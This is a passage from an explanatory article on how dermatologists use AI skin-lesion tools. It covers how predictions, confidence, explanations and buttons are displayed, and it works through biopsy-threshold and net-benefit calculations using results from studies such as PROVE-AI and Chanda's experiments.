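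In a skin clinic, a missed treatment would correspond to a missed cancer. A tool that listed probabilities for nevus and keratosis but withheld the one for melanoma could mislead in the same way. Withholding the whole prediction might be safer, because nothing on the screen would steer the clinician towards another diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either the full prediction or none, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong AI predictions.

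Practice with decision-support tools might also help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so practice may not explain the difference.

The experiment made selective prediction look easier than it is. Jabbour and colleagues knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction and very few right ones. A real tool has to use something like the model's confidence to decide which predictions to hide. This might work fairly well for ADAE, which was less accurate than the dermatologists on the 15% or so of lesions where it was least confident, so hiding those predictions would have done little harm.

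With some chatbots, a service that referred only the low-confidence cases to a clinician would not pick out the difficult ones. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared the confidence of three general models with that of dermatologists who had assessed the same cases. Each model's confidence in its first choice averaged just over 4 out of 5 and hardly fell when the dermatologists were unsure. The correlation between the model's confidence and the dermatologists' (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini. These models are smaller or older than the two that Lynch tested, but GPT-6 Astra was also 95% confident when it mistook a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma.

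Another option is to show the prediction only when the clinician is unsure. Heinlein and colleagues found that ADAE's confidence had little correlation with the dermatologists', so clinicians would have to report how sure they were. This approach would also withhold some useful warnings, because even the most confident dermatologists missed more melanomas than ADAE did.

Groh and colleagues used a simpler rule, with their website showing the AI's suggestion only when it differed from the diagnosis the physician had entered. This saves time and avoids explicitly confirming a diagnosis that both the physician and the AI may have got wrong. But regular users will soon realise that no message means the AI agrees.

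### Confidence, wording and buttons

A tool that shows a prediction can also show how confident the model is. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, participants who were shown low confidence agreed with the AI less often and took longer over the diagnosis, but were not measurably more accurate. High confidence had no clear effect on agreement or diagnosis time.

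In the 2020 skin experiment, by contrast, a high probability for the CNN's first choice made raters more likely to switch. Participants in the breast cancer study may have assumed the AI was confident unless the display showed otherwise, which would explain why only low confidence affected them.

Clinicians also form their own view of a tool's accuracy. Physicians in Groh's experiment could judge the AI only by the feedback they received after each image. When the weaker and improved versions made identical suggestions, dermatologists changed their list of diagnoses 40% of the time with the weaker version and 47% with the improved one. Primary care physicians did so 54% and 61% of the time, respectively. Both groups had apparently noticed how often the AI was right and adjusted their trust. A clinic can rarely offer such feedback, but a tool could instead display its past accuracy on similar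 lesions.

Some tools replace the probabilities with a risk band such as "low risk" or "high risk". A band relates directly to what to do next, but its meaning depends on the developer's thresholds. A 5% chance of melanoma could be "low risk" in one product and "suspicious" in another. A named diagnosis such as "seborrhoeic keratosis" gives the probable identity of the lesion but not the chance that it is dangerous. The closest test of bands against named diagnoses is Tschandl's comparison, in which the malignancy probability did not help raters name lesions. Dermatologists have to name the lesion and also decide what to do about it, so it makes sense to show the probability of malignancy above the full list.

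Cautious wording is not necessarily safer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three kinds of advice: a recommended treatment, options to consider, and options to avoid. When the AI offered options to consider, participants' agreement with it depended less on whether the advice was good. Listing options to avoid had little effect overall, but when the AI wrongly advised against good plans, the share of participants choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A skin tool that displays "consider melanoma" may therefore need as much testing as one that displays "melanoma".

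The order of the buttons can affect the diagnosis. In Groh's experiment, physicians could put the AI's suggestion first on their list of diagnoses, add it lower down, or keep their list as it was. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw the buttons in that order, and the rest saw them in reverse. When the button for putting the suggestion first was at the bottom, physicians chose it nine percentage points less often and added the suggestion lower on their list nine points more often. The order made no clear difference to how often they ignored the suggestion.

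With that layout, the accuracy of leading diagnoses was 12 points lower among dermatologists and 7 points lower among primary care physicians. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, which is surprisingly large for dermatologists. Each suggestion that a physician adds to the list instead of putting first can eliminate at most one correct leading diagnosis, so a nine-point shift can't fully explain a 12-point drop unless the layout affected dermatologists more than other physicians.

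Putting "change" at the top may not help with every tool. Groh's AI was more accurate than the physicians, so anything that made its suggestion easier to accept tended to help. The same layout could make an expert less accurate if they are better than the model. The experiment also dealt mainly with rashes. The order of the list may matter less for a suspicious lesion, because a dermatologist may remove it whether melanoma is first or second.

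A screen can also let the clinician sort possible diagnoses instead of pressing a "keep" or "change" button. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) presents a prototype for skin cancer in which the clinician drags diagnoses from the "Other Diagnosis" list to the "Your Diagnosis" list. The clinician can also confirm or correct the features that the AI has identified, and the screen marks confirmed features in blue and unchecked ones in grey. This design would let a dermatologist keep melanoma on the list while accepting that a keratosis is more likely. Using it would take longer than pressing a button, and its effect on accuracy is unknown.

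The table compares the main design choices and notes which evidence comes from outside dermatology.

| Design choice | Possible benefit | Main risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every diagnosis | Clinicians can see how close the alternatives are | They may take comfort from a diagnosis with a low probability | Moderate to strong: improved diagnosis in a large dermatology experiment |
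| One malignancy probability or risk band | Relates directly to the decision to refer or remove | Conceals disagreements about the type of lesion | Moderate that it does not help to name lesions; weak for other decisions |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | Clinicians can compare lesions for themselves | Slow, and images chosen to match a wrong prediction make it more persuasive | Moderate: two dermatology experiments found no clear advantage over simpler displays |
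| Ratings by other clinicians | Improves diagnosis | Rarely available for a new patient | Moderate: one dermatology experiment |
| Prediction shown at once | Saves a step | Anchoring on a wrong prediction | Moderate for anchoring, from pathology (outside dermatology); weaker in dermatology |
| Prediction shown after a recorded diagnosis | Preserves an independent judgement and shows who switched | Takes longer, and clinicians may defend their first answer | Mixed: better accuracy outside dermatology, no clear difference within it |
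| Prediction withheld when likely to be wrong | Fewer false alarms | Clinicians may take the missing prediction as reassurance | Moderate: one large experiment outside dermatology |
| Stated confidence | A low figure encourages caution | Misleading if the model is just as confident when wrong | Mixed: dermatology, and breast cancer care (outside dermatology) |
| "Change" button placed first | Clinicians more often put good advice first | They may also put bad advice first | Weak for skin cancer: one experiment, mainly on rashes |

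## Using explanations to check a prediction

Some tools display an explanation with a prediction, such as a coloured patch over part of the lesion or a list of features the model has detected. Developers call this explainable AI. In principle, a dermatologist who disagrees with the model can check whether the explanation is sound.

Reasons could make clinicians better at judging predictions, or they could simply make them readier to accept them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference, which is close to what d′ measures. Trust can rise without it. Suppose explanations had made Maron's dermatologists switch ten percentage points more often in every disagreement, whoever was right. They would have switched 56% of the time when only the CNN was right and 49% of the time when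 only they were. Their d′ would still have been 0.18, but their accuracy would have risen from 73.5% to about 75%:

55% + (27% × 0.56) + (10% × 0.51) = 75.2%

The same change would have lowered the accuracy of a clinician who was better than the AI, from 76% to about 74% in the earlier example. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that explanations help clinicians catch wrong predictions. To test that, an experiment has to measure clinicians' accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

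### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's score. Allen and colleagues found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen used image-based explanations, most commonly Grad-CAM, and only eight studied how people interacted with the explanations.

Grad-CAM usually works on the last of a CNN's pattern-detecting layers. By that stage, the network has reduced the photograph to a stack of small grids, each with high values where a particular learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the predicted diagnosis would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and uses the result as that grid's weight. It then adds the grids together:

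Heat at a point = sum over all grids of (weight of the grid × its value at that point)

The software discards negative totals, stretches the result to the size of the photograph and lays it over the lesion in colour. The grids are coarse, so the coloured area is often a broad blob. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that Grad-CAM may miss precise structures, and that saliency maps, another common kind of explanation, can change substantially after small changes to the image.

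A more basic problem is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction, but not why. Suppose the map for a melanoma prediction is red over the lower left edge of a mole. A dermatologist looks there, finds some dark dots and assumes that they explain the prediction. But the model may have responded to the colour, a hair, or a pattern that nobody has named. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) calls this the interpretability gap and warns that it invites confirmation bias, because the clinician supplies the missing reason. If the red area also contains a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark, the dermatologist can't tell whether the model responded to that or to the lesion.

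Heat maps are more useful for finding models that rely on the wrong part of the picture than for helping a clinician check one patient's prediction, because a map can be centred on the lesion even when the prediction is wrong. When Chanda and colleagues compared two networks, the average heat inside the lesion was 35.9 times the heat outside it for one and only 4.1 times for the other. A developer could use this difference to choose the first network over the second.

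Xu and colleagues tested heat maps shown alongside the AI's prediction. With the maps, accuracy among members of the public rose by 9.5 percentage points when the prediction was right and fell by 15.3 points when it was wrong. Each change was a little under a point larger than with the prediction alone, so the maps did not help people spot errors and may have made them slightly more likely to follow the AI. Among primary care physicians, heat maps raised confidence by about three points but did not improve accuracy more than the prediction alone did.

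### From image to features to diagnosis

A concept-based model gives its reasons in dermatologists' own vocabulary. To build one, Chanda's team asked 14 dermatologists to mark the features they could see in 3,611 dermoscopic images of melanomas and nevi, with the diagnosis already known. The resulting model handles a new image in three steps:

1. The network scores the image for each feature on a fixed list. The melanoma features include thick or branched lines, grey patterns, and black dots at the edge of the lesion.
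2. The software names the features it has detected and outlines the region that most influenced each score. It describes a score above 0.7 as "strong evidence".
3. If the model has detected at least two melanoma features, the diagnosis is melanoma. Otherwise it is nevus.

Suppose the model diagnoses melanoma because it detects thick, branched lines and black dots at the edge of a mole on a woman's calf. The dermatologist can then check whether the lines and the dots are each there. The team drew outlines instead of coloured maps because the dermatologists they consulted complained that the colours hid the lesion.

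Requiring the model to name features did not make it less accurate. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary version of the same network. The named features help explain the diagnosis, but the only explanation for a high "black dots" score is the outline around the dots. *DermKG* (2026) points out that a model working only from descriptions cannot separate diseases that share the same description, however well it detects the features. It can still do much better at placing a lesion in a broad category.

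Explanations also help least with the most dangerous mistake, labelling a melanoma as a nevus. Most of the nevus features on the list describe an absence of melanoma features, such as "only one pattern and only one colour". To check that, the dermatologist has to search the whole lesion for something the model missed, so an outline is little help. The model's most common reason for calling a lesion a nevus gave the clinician nothing to check. It was "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma, which one of the 14 dermatologists had chosen for most of the nevi.

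### The same lesions with and without reasons

In 2022, Chanda and colleagues tested this model with 116 clinicians: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one specialist nurse. In the first round, which seven of them missed, the clinicians each diagnosed about 15 dermoscopic images without AI and marked the features behind each diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with the AI's predictions, and after at least two more weeks, with both its predictions and explanations.

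| | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all images | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's predictions clearly improved the clinicians' accuracy. Adding explanations raised it by only another 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. But compared with the round that showed only predictions, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses rose by 18%.

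The AI was right on about 80% of the images, so the agreement figures imply that explanations raised clinicians' agreement with it by roughly two percentage points when it was right and five when it was wrong. In every 100 images, that would add between one and two correct diagnoses and remove about one. The five-point rise could be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11). But there is no sign that the clinicians became better at rejecting wrong predictions, and their trust seems to have increased in both right and wrong ones.

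The clinicians did not trust the AI less when its explanations showed weak evidence. Their average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when the AI had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had strong evidence for none.

Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), who all worked on the study, later published the counts for these disagreements in a reply to critics. With explanations, the clinicians ended up with the AI's diagnosis in 199 of the 359 cases in which only the AI had been right (55%), and in 64 of the 146 in which only they had been right (44%). That gives a d′ of about 0.29, which is still very low. Without explanations, they had reached the AI's diagnosis in 189 of the same 359 cases, so they corrected ten more errors with explanations.

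These rates are less precise than Maron's because the clinicians could not see their earlier answers. In 7% of the cases in which their first diagnosis and the AI's were both right, they switched to a wrong one. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have led them to reject the AI's diagnosis. Ordinary inconsistency over several weeks could also explain these switches, and would account for some of the others.

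The reply also divides the clinicians by how well they did without AI. The best 15 made 26 mistakes in 205 diagnoses without AI and 38 with the explained predictions. Wies and colleagues take this as confirmation that AI made the best clinicians less accurate. Part of this drop was probably inevitable, because anyone picked for a high score on about 15 images is likely to have been a little lucky and to do worse next time. The same effect exaggerates the gain among the 20 weakest clinicians, whose accuracy rose from 47% to 64%.

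### The eye-tracking study

A newer experiment found a larger benefit. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

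A gain of 2.8 points on 16 images amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. It is unlikely to be chance, but the explanations may not have caused it. Everyone saw the predictions alone first, then the same images in the same order with explanations, about three weeks later on average, so any benefit from practice counts as a benefit of explanations. People can get better at a task, or more used to a tool, without remembering the images, so the radiology research that Chanda and colleagues cite, which found that doctors remember images poorly, doesn't rule out a practice effect. No group saw the images twice without explanations, and no group saw the explanations first, so the study can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice.

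The 2024 study also always showed explanations last but found a gain of only 0.9 points, which suggests that practice alone adds little. The investigators offer other reasons for the better result in 2025: the AI was more accurate, it showed only the feature it was most confident about, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust. Both results are also compatible with a true gain of one or two points.

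The eye-tracking measured fixations, the brief pauses when the eyes settle on one point.

| Average fixations per image | Dermatologist agreed with the AI | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Prediction and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Chanda and colleagues interpret the higher fixation counts during disagreements as a sign of greater mental effort. A conflicting prediction may make a dermatologist look again, but difficult lesions would also produce both more looking and more disagreement. The five or six extra fixations added less than two seconds, since each lasted about 0.3 seconds on average. Explanations did not reduce the extra looking. Eye movements can't show whether a dermatologist was testing the AI's reasons or searching for support for their own.

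There is a faint hint that the explanations did more than persuade the dermatologists to agree with the AI. If that had been their only effect, accuracy could not have risen by more than agreement did. In the 753 diagnoses in the eye-movement analysis, disagreements with the AI fell from 109 to 95, or by about two percentage points, slightly less than the rise in accuracy. But the gap between the two changes is tiny, and the accuracy figures cover more diagnoses than the eye-movement analysis does. For images the AI got wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two phases.

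### Reasons in sentences

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong prediction. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, to explain another model's predictions. When that model mistook an atypical nevus for a melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited the lesion's asymmetry. Atypical nevi are often asymmetrical, so the explanation was plausible but did not justify the diagnosis. Written explanations raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the prediction was wrong, the largest changes of any display in the experiment. According to Zewe, vague or generic explanations convinced people more.

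The primary care physicians gained about eight points less from predictions with written explanations than from predictions alone, although the difference could be due to chance. One apparent benefit of the explanations was that, among physicians who saw them, the more confident ones tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

Results from radiology are more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) found that physicians were 7.2 percentage points more accurate when a language model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave only its answer. They conclude that the steps helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. Step-by-step reasoning about a written case may be easier to check than a sentence about the outline of a mole.

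Citations can also help clinicians judge whether an answer is right. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment with CORA, the language model that cites its sources, CORA's answers were right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The physicians therefore had good reason to switch to CORA's answer more readily when a source seemed supportive. When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, it was CORA 84% of the time if the physician saw support and 67% if not. Even when the physician saw support, CORA was still wrong in about one in six of these disagreements.

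### Correcting a feature

Some concept-based models let a clinician change a feature and recalculate the diagnosis. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) describes one version, in which the clinician's entry replaces the model's score for that feature and the other scores stay the same. The final part of the model, which turns features into a diagnosis, then runs again without retraining.

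Take the mole on the woman's calf, and suppose that the model weighs the features instead of counting them. With invented weights, the calculation might be:

Score = −2 + (1.6 × branched lines) + (1.4 × black dots) + (1.5 × grey pattern)

Probability of melanoma = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The dermatologist magnifies the image and sees that the "black dots" are the stubs of shaved hairs, so she sets that feature to zero. She then checks the rest of the list and notices a grey pattern near the centre that the model had almost ruled out.

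| | Model's own scores | After removing the dots | After also adding the grey pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick, branched lines | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Black dots at the edge | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey pattern | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Probability of melanoma | 67% | 40% | 72% |

If the clinician had stopped after the first correction, the model would have leaned towards nevus, and she would have had a good reason to override its original prediction. Her correction was right, but she would have checked only the evidence against her own diagnosis. A tool could reduce this risk by asking the clinician to confirm every feature, including those the model did not detect, though that would take longer.

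The calculation also treats whatever the clinician enters as correct. In the first round of the 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between the features that pairs of clinicians chose for the same lesion, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.28, about the same as the overlap between the clinicians and the AI. Another dermatologist might therefore correct different features of the same mole and get a different probability.

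On darker skin, the clinician and the model may make the same mistake. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined a public set of skin images with labelled features. Within the same disease, the labellers had recorded redness less often and pigment changes more often on dark skin, where redness is harder to see. A model trained on those labels repeated the pattern on new images. A clinician who looks at the same photograph may also miss the redness, and would then leave the model's mistake uncorrected.

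Practising dermatologists in both of Chanda's skin-image experiments could read the explanations but not correct them. In the 2025 version, changing a feature would not have altered the diagnosis anyway, because the team had given the model separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features to make it more accurate. The features on the screen therefore no longer determined the prediction they appeared to explain. A dermatologist who found that a listed feature was absent might still not know whether the diagnosis depended on it.

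## Turning a disagreement into a biopsy decision

When a dermatologist diagnoses a lesion as a nevus and a model classifies it as a melanoma, the patient still needs to know whether to have it removed. That depends on whether the remaining risk of melanoma justifies a biopsy. A dermatologist can think a nevus is more likely and still want a pathologist to examine the lesion.

Dermatologists often biopsy a lesion to be safe even when their diagnosis is not melanoma. The German dermatologists studied by Heinlein and colleagues diagnosed only 479 of 653 melanomas as melanoma, but they removed all 653 as suspicious. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, which covered 792 lesions, local pathologists diagnosed melanoma in 42 that the dermatologist had called something else but had biopsied to be safe. If a model had classified those 42 lesions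 as melanoma, it would have disagreed with the dermatologists' diagnoses, but the lesions would have been biopsied either way.

### How much risk justifies a biopsy

The lowest probability of disease at which a clinician would act is called the threshold probability. It is separate from the threshold on a model's score. At the threshold probability, the expected harm of leaving the lesion equals the expected harm of removing it:

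Probability of melanoma × harm of missing it = probability of no melanoma × harm of an unnecessary biopsy

A dermatologist whose threshold for biopsy is a 5% risk of melanoma is treating one missed melanoma as equal in harm to 19 unnecessary biopsies, because 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. At a 2% threshold the ratio is 49, and at 20% it is 4. Dermatologists can use this method without measuring the harms, but they implicitly choose a ratio when they pick a threshold.

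Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain why the threshold risk for biopsy varies. A patient with school-age children may worry most about missing a cancer, while another may dislike invasive procedures. A more effective treatment also justifies a lower threshold, because finding the disease does more good. They consider a threshold below 2% or 3% hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but think it might be reasonable for skin biopsy.

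Clinicians' thresholds differ too. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* notes that each clinician's threshold shifts with the patient and the test. In the nine studies of dermatologists in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, the lowest sensitivity was 41.8% and the highest was 96.6%, while specificity varied between 29.3% and 97.0%. Differences in skill and patient mix must explain some of that spread, but some probably comes from how readily each group suspected melanoma.

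Two people can agree that a lesion has a 4% chance of being melanoma and disagree about whether to remove it. A training study, *Melanoma toolkit for early detection for primary care clinicians*, separated the two judgements by first asking clinicians how certain they would need to be before doing a biopsy, then having them rate the probability of melanoma in each image. A dermatologist who answers both questions can see whether a disagreement with a model is about the risk or about how much risk to accept.

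### How an output changes the risk

In the PROVE-AI study, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023, *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*) tested ADAE, the model that Heinlein's team also used, on 603 lesions from 435 patients in New York and New Jersey. A dermatologist had already decided to biopsy each lesion for possible melanoma. The investigators set ADAE's threshold at the score at which it had detected 95% of melanomas in an earlier collection of images.

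| | Lesions | Melanomas | Risk of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 603 | 95 | 15.8% |
| Flagged by ADAE | 410 | 92 | 22.4% |
| Cleared by ADAE | 193 | 3 | 1.6% |

A dermatologist who biopsies at a 5% risk of melanoma would still biopsy the average flagged lesion and would leave the average cleared one. But the 1.6% risk for cleared lesions is based on only three melanomas, and a standard calculation puts the plausible range at about 0.5% to 4.5%. A dermatologist who biopsies at 2% therefore can't be sure that a cleared lesion is safe to leave.

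These are averages, and the dermatologist may have started with a higher or lower suspicion. To update an individual risk, the dermatologist converts it to odds and multiplies by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often melanomas and other lesions get the same output:

Ratio for a flag = 96.8% of melanomas ÷ 62.6% of other lesions = 1.55

Ratio for a clearance = 3.2% of melanomas ÷ 37.4% of other lesions = 0.084

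| Risk before the output | Risk if flagged | Risk if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 50.8% | 5.3% |

At a threshold probability of 5%, ADAE's output affects the plan only for the lesion in the middle row. The dermatologist would biopsy the last lesion but not the first, regardless of the output. On these figures, the output can affect the decision only if the starting risk is between about 3% and 38%.

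A clearance also changes the odds of melanoma far more than a flag does. It divides them by about 12, while a flag multiplies them by only 1.5 because ADAE at this setting flagged nearly two-thirds of the lesions that were not melanomas.

The ratios depend on the setting. In Germany, Heinlein's team used a setting at which ADAE caught 92.2% of melanomas and cleared 67.3% of other lesions. Melanomas were also much more common there, so 51 of the 669 lesions that ADAE cleared were melanomas. A cleared lesion therefore had a 7.6% risk of being a melanoma, which is enough to justify a biopsy at a threshold of 5%.

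When fewer lesions are melanomas, a flagged lesion is less likely to be melanoma and a cleared one is more likely to be benign. Marchetti and colleagues also ran ADAE on 408 lesions that the same clinics had biopsied but not enrolled, of which 6% were melanomas. About 9% of the lesions it flagged were melanomas, and none of the lesions it cleared were. Because predictive values depend on how common melanoma is, those from a specialist clinic don't apply to a referral service such as DERM's.

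Some lesions need a different likelihood ratio. Among lesions more than 6 mm across, ADAE flagged 83% of the non-melanomas, so a flag raised the risk of melanoma only from 28% to about 32%. Its specificity was also lower in patients aged 65 or over and for lesions on the head and neck. Because the dermatologist and the model have looked at the same lesion, the real change in risk is probably somewhat smaller than in the table.

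### What dermatologists would have done in PROVE-AI

Before seeing ADAE's score, the dermatologists in PROVE-AI estimated the probability that each lesion was a melanoma. The score appeared within a minute, along with a map of the image regions that influenced it. The dermatologists then gave a new estimate and said whether, if they could change the plan, they would still biopsy the lesion, monitor it for a short time, use a non-invasive test, or return the patient to routine follow-up.

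Marchetti and colleagues report how many flagged and cleared lesions the dermatologists would have biopsied, how many melanomas they would have missed, and how many of the cleared melanomas they would have biopsied. The table below is derived from those totals. "Spare" means any choice other than biopsy.

| ADAE's output | Dermatologist's choice | Lesions | Melanomas | Risk of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
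| Flagged | Biopsy | 386 | 89 | 23.1% |
| Flagged | Spare (override) | 24 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Cleared | Biopsy (override) | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Cleared | Spare | 151 | 1 | 0.7% |

The dermatologists would have overridden ADAE on 66 lesions. They would not have biopsied 24 that it flagged, which would have avoided 21 unnecessary biopsies but missed 3 melanomas, or 7 biopsies avoided for each melanoma missed. At a biopsy threshold of 5%, which treats a missed melanoma as being as harmful as 19 unnecessary biopsies, those overrides would have done more harm than good. The dermatologists would also have biopsied 42 lesions that ADAE cleared, finding 2 melanomas and performing 40 unnecessary biopsies. That is 20 unnecessary biopsies for each melanoma found, so the benefit and harm would have been almost equal at the same threshold.

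Overall, the dermatologists' final choices had a sensitivity of 95.8% and a specificity of 33.7%, compared with 96.8% and 37.4% for ADAE alone. Their overrides would have led to one more missed melanoma and 19 more unnecessary biopsies. A difference of one melanoma is far too small to show that ADAE makes better decisions, but there is no sign that the overrides helped.

A measure called net benefit combines both kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the formula, which subtracts unnecessary biopsies from the cancers found after weighting them by the odds at the threshold probability. For all 603 lesions at a threshold of 5%, the results are:

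Biopsy everything: 95 − 508/19 = 68.3

Dermatologists with ADAE: 91 − 337/19 = 73.3

ADAE alone: 92 − 318/19 = 75.3

The dermatologists' choices were therefore worth as much as finding 73 melanomas with no unnecessary biopsies, about five more than the existing policy of biopsying every lesion. The advantage disappears at very low thresholds. Their choices would have spared 171 non-melanomas a biopsy and missed 4 melanomas, a ratio of about 43 to 1, so biopsying every lesion is better for anyone willing to do more than 43 unnecessary biopsies to find one melanoma. The formula counts the biopsy of any non-melanoma as unnecessary, although 22 of the non-melanomas were other skin cancers. ADAE flagged all 22, and the dermatologists would have biopsied them.

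The same reasoning can help choose the model's threshold. At a stricter threshold, intended to catch 90% of melanomas, ADAE would have cleared 111 more lesions that weren't melanomas, but also 7 more melanomas. That avoids about 16 biopsies for each extra melanoma missed, which is worthwhile for someone who would biopsy at a 10% chance of melanoma but not for someone who would biopsy at 5%.

ADAE made the dermatologists better at ranking lesions by risk. The chance that they gave a randomly chosen melanoma a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-melanoma rose from 78% to 82%. But their average estimate also rose, from 20% to 24%, although only 16% of the lesions were melanomas. Inflated estimates push more lesions over the threshold for a biopsy even if the ranking is good. Vickers and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with a prediction model whose estimates are divided by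 ten. The model still ranks patients just as well, but a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and doesn't get a biopsy.

All these choices were hypothetical. The dermatologists biopsied every lesion as planned, so they could say they would spare one without endangering the patient. Because they had already decided to biopsy every lesion, the study could only show them changing their minds against a biopsy in response to ADAE. It can't show what happens when a model flags a lesion that a dermatologist was about to leave alone.

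Only 11 dermatologists took part, and their biopsy decisions varied widely. Five of them enrolled 97% of the lesions. One of those five enrolled 389 and would have spared 141 lesions a biopsy without missing a melanoma, while two others would still have biopsied everything. All four missed melanomas were invasive and were in patients of a single dermatologist, as were all three melanomas that ADAE cleared. That dermatologist would have sent two of the four patients to routine follow-up, monitored one and given one an adhesive patch test, so a later check might have caught some of the melanomas.

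### When caution is sound

Clinicians often respond more strongly when an AI calls a lesion malignant than when it calls one benign, as Maron's dermatologists did when they switched mostly from benign to malignant. In one survey, 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if an AI called it malignant. But 73% said a benign output would not make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they thought malignant. Karampinis, Zoumpourli and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, quote both figures from a research letter that Caroline Nelson, Carrie Kovarik and colleagues published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2021. The respondents were 121 fellows of the American Academy of Dermatology, according to Pearson's *Dermatologists wary about AI, more sanguine on AuI*.

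The survey recorded what dermatologists expected to do, at a time when few had used such a tool. The dermatologists in PROVE-AI were much more willing to accept the AI's reassurance, and would have skipped the biopsy for 78% of the lesions that ADAE cleared. They may have felt freer to say this because the biopsies were going ahead anyway. They were also less worried to begin with, estimating the lesions' melanoma risk at 20% on average, whereas the survey was about lesions that the dermatologist suspected were malignant.

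That difference in starting risk largely determines whether the caution is justified. If a dermatologist thinks a lesion has a 40% chance of being melanoma, a clearance from ADAE still leaves a risk of just over 5%, so a biopsy is reasonable. In Heinlein's study, the 22% risk among lesions that only the dermatologist had called melanoma would have justified ignoring a clearance from ADAE at any threshold in common use. Caution is also sensible when the model is known to perform poorly on that kind of lesion, such as a melanoma without pigment.

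Acting on an AI warning can be just as worthwhile. In the German study, lesions that only ADAE had called melanoma had a 40% risk of being melanoma. Removing them all would mean about 1.5 unnecessary operations for each melanoma found, far fewer than 19.

If the starting risk of melanoma is 10% and a sensitive model classifies the lesion as benign, the risk falls to about 0.9%. A dermatologist who still biopsies all such lesions will biopsy more than 100 benign ones for each melanoma found. A warning can also be too weak to justify a biopsy when the starting risk is low. A flag from ADAE raises a 2% risk to only about 3%, so a dermatologist with a 5% threshold still has no reason to biopsy.

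*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* gives a small example of AI warnings that added false alarms without catching more melanomas. Of 61 lesions with biopsy results, six were melanomas. Dermatologists called nine lesions suspicious on their own and 12 after seeing AI scores, but they caught five melanomas both times. The three AI tools each flagged between 25 and 38 lesions, and none caught more than five melanomas. Most of the dermatologists' assessments came from people with less than two years' experience, who may have been easier to alarm.

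A useful tool should do more than make clinicians cautious, because anyone can catch more cancers by biopsying more lesions. *Clinical Utility of a Digital Dermoscopy Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Device* included 900 assessments of cancers and 900 of benign lesions. With the device, dermatologists chose to act on more cancers (820 instead of 759) and fewer benign lesions (261 instead of 284), whereas a lower threshold alone would have increased both numbers.

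### Training a model on the costs of mistakes

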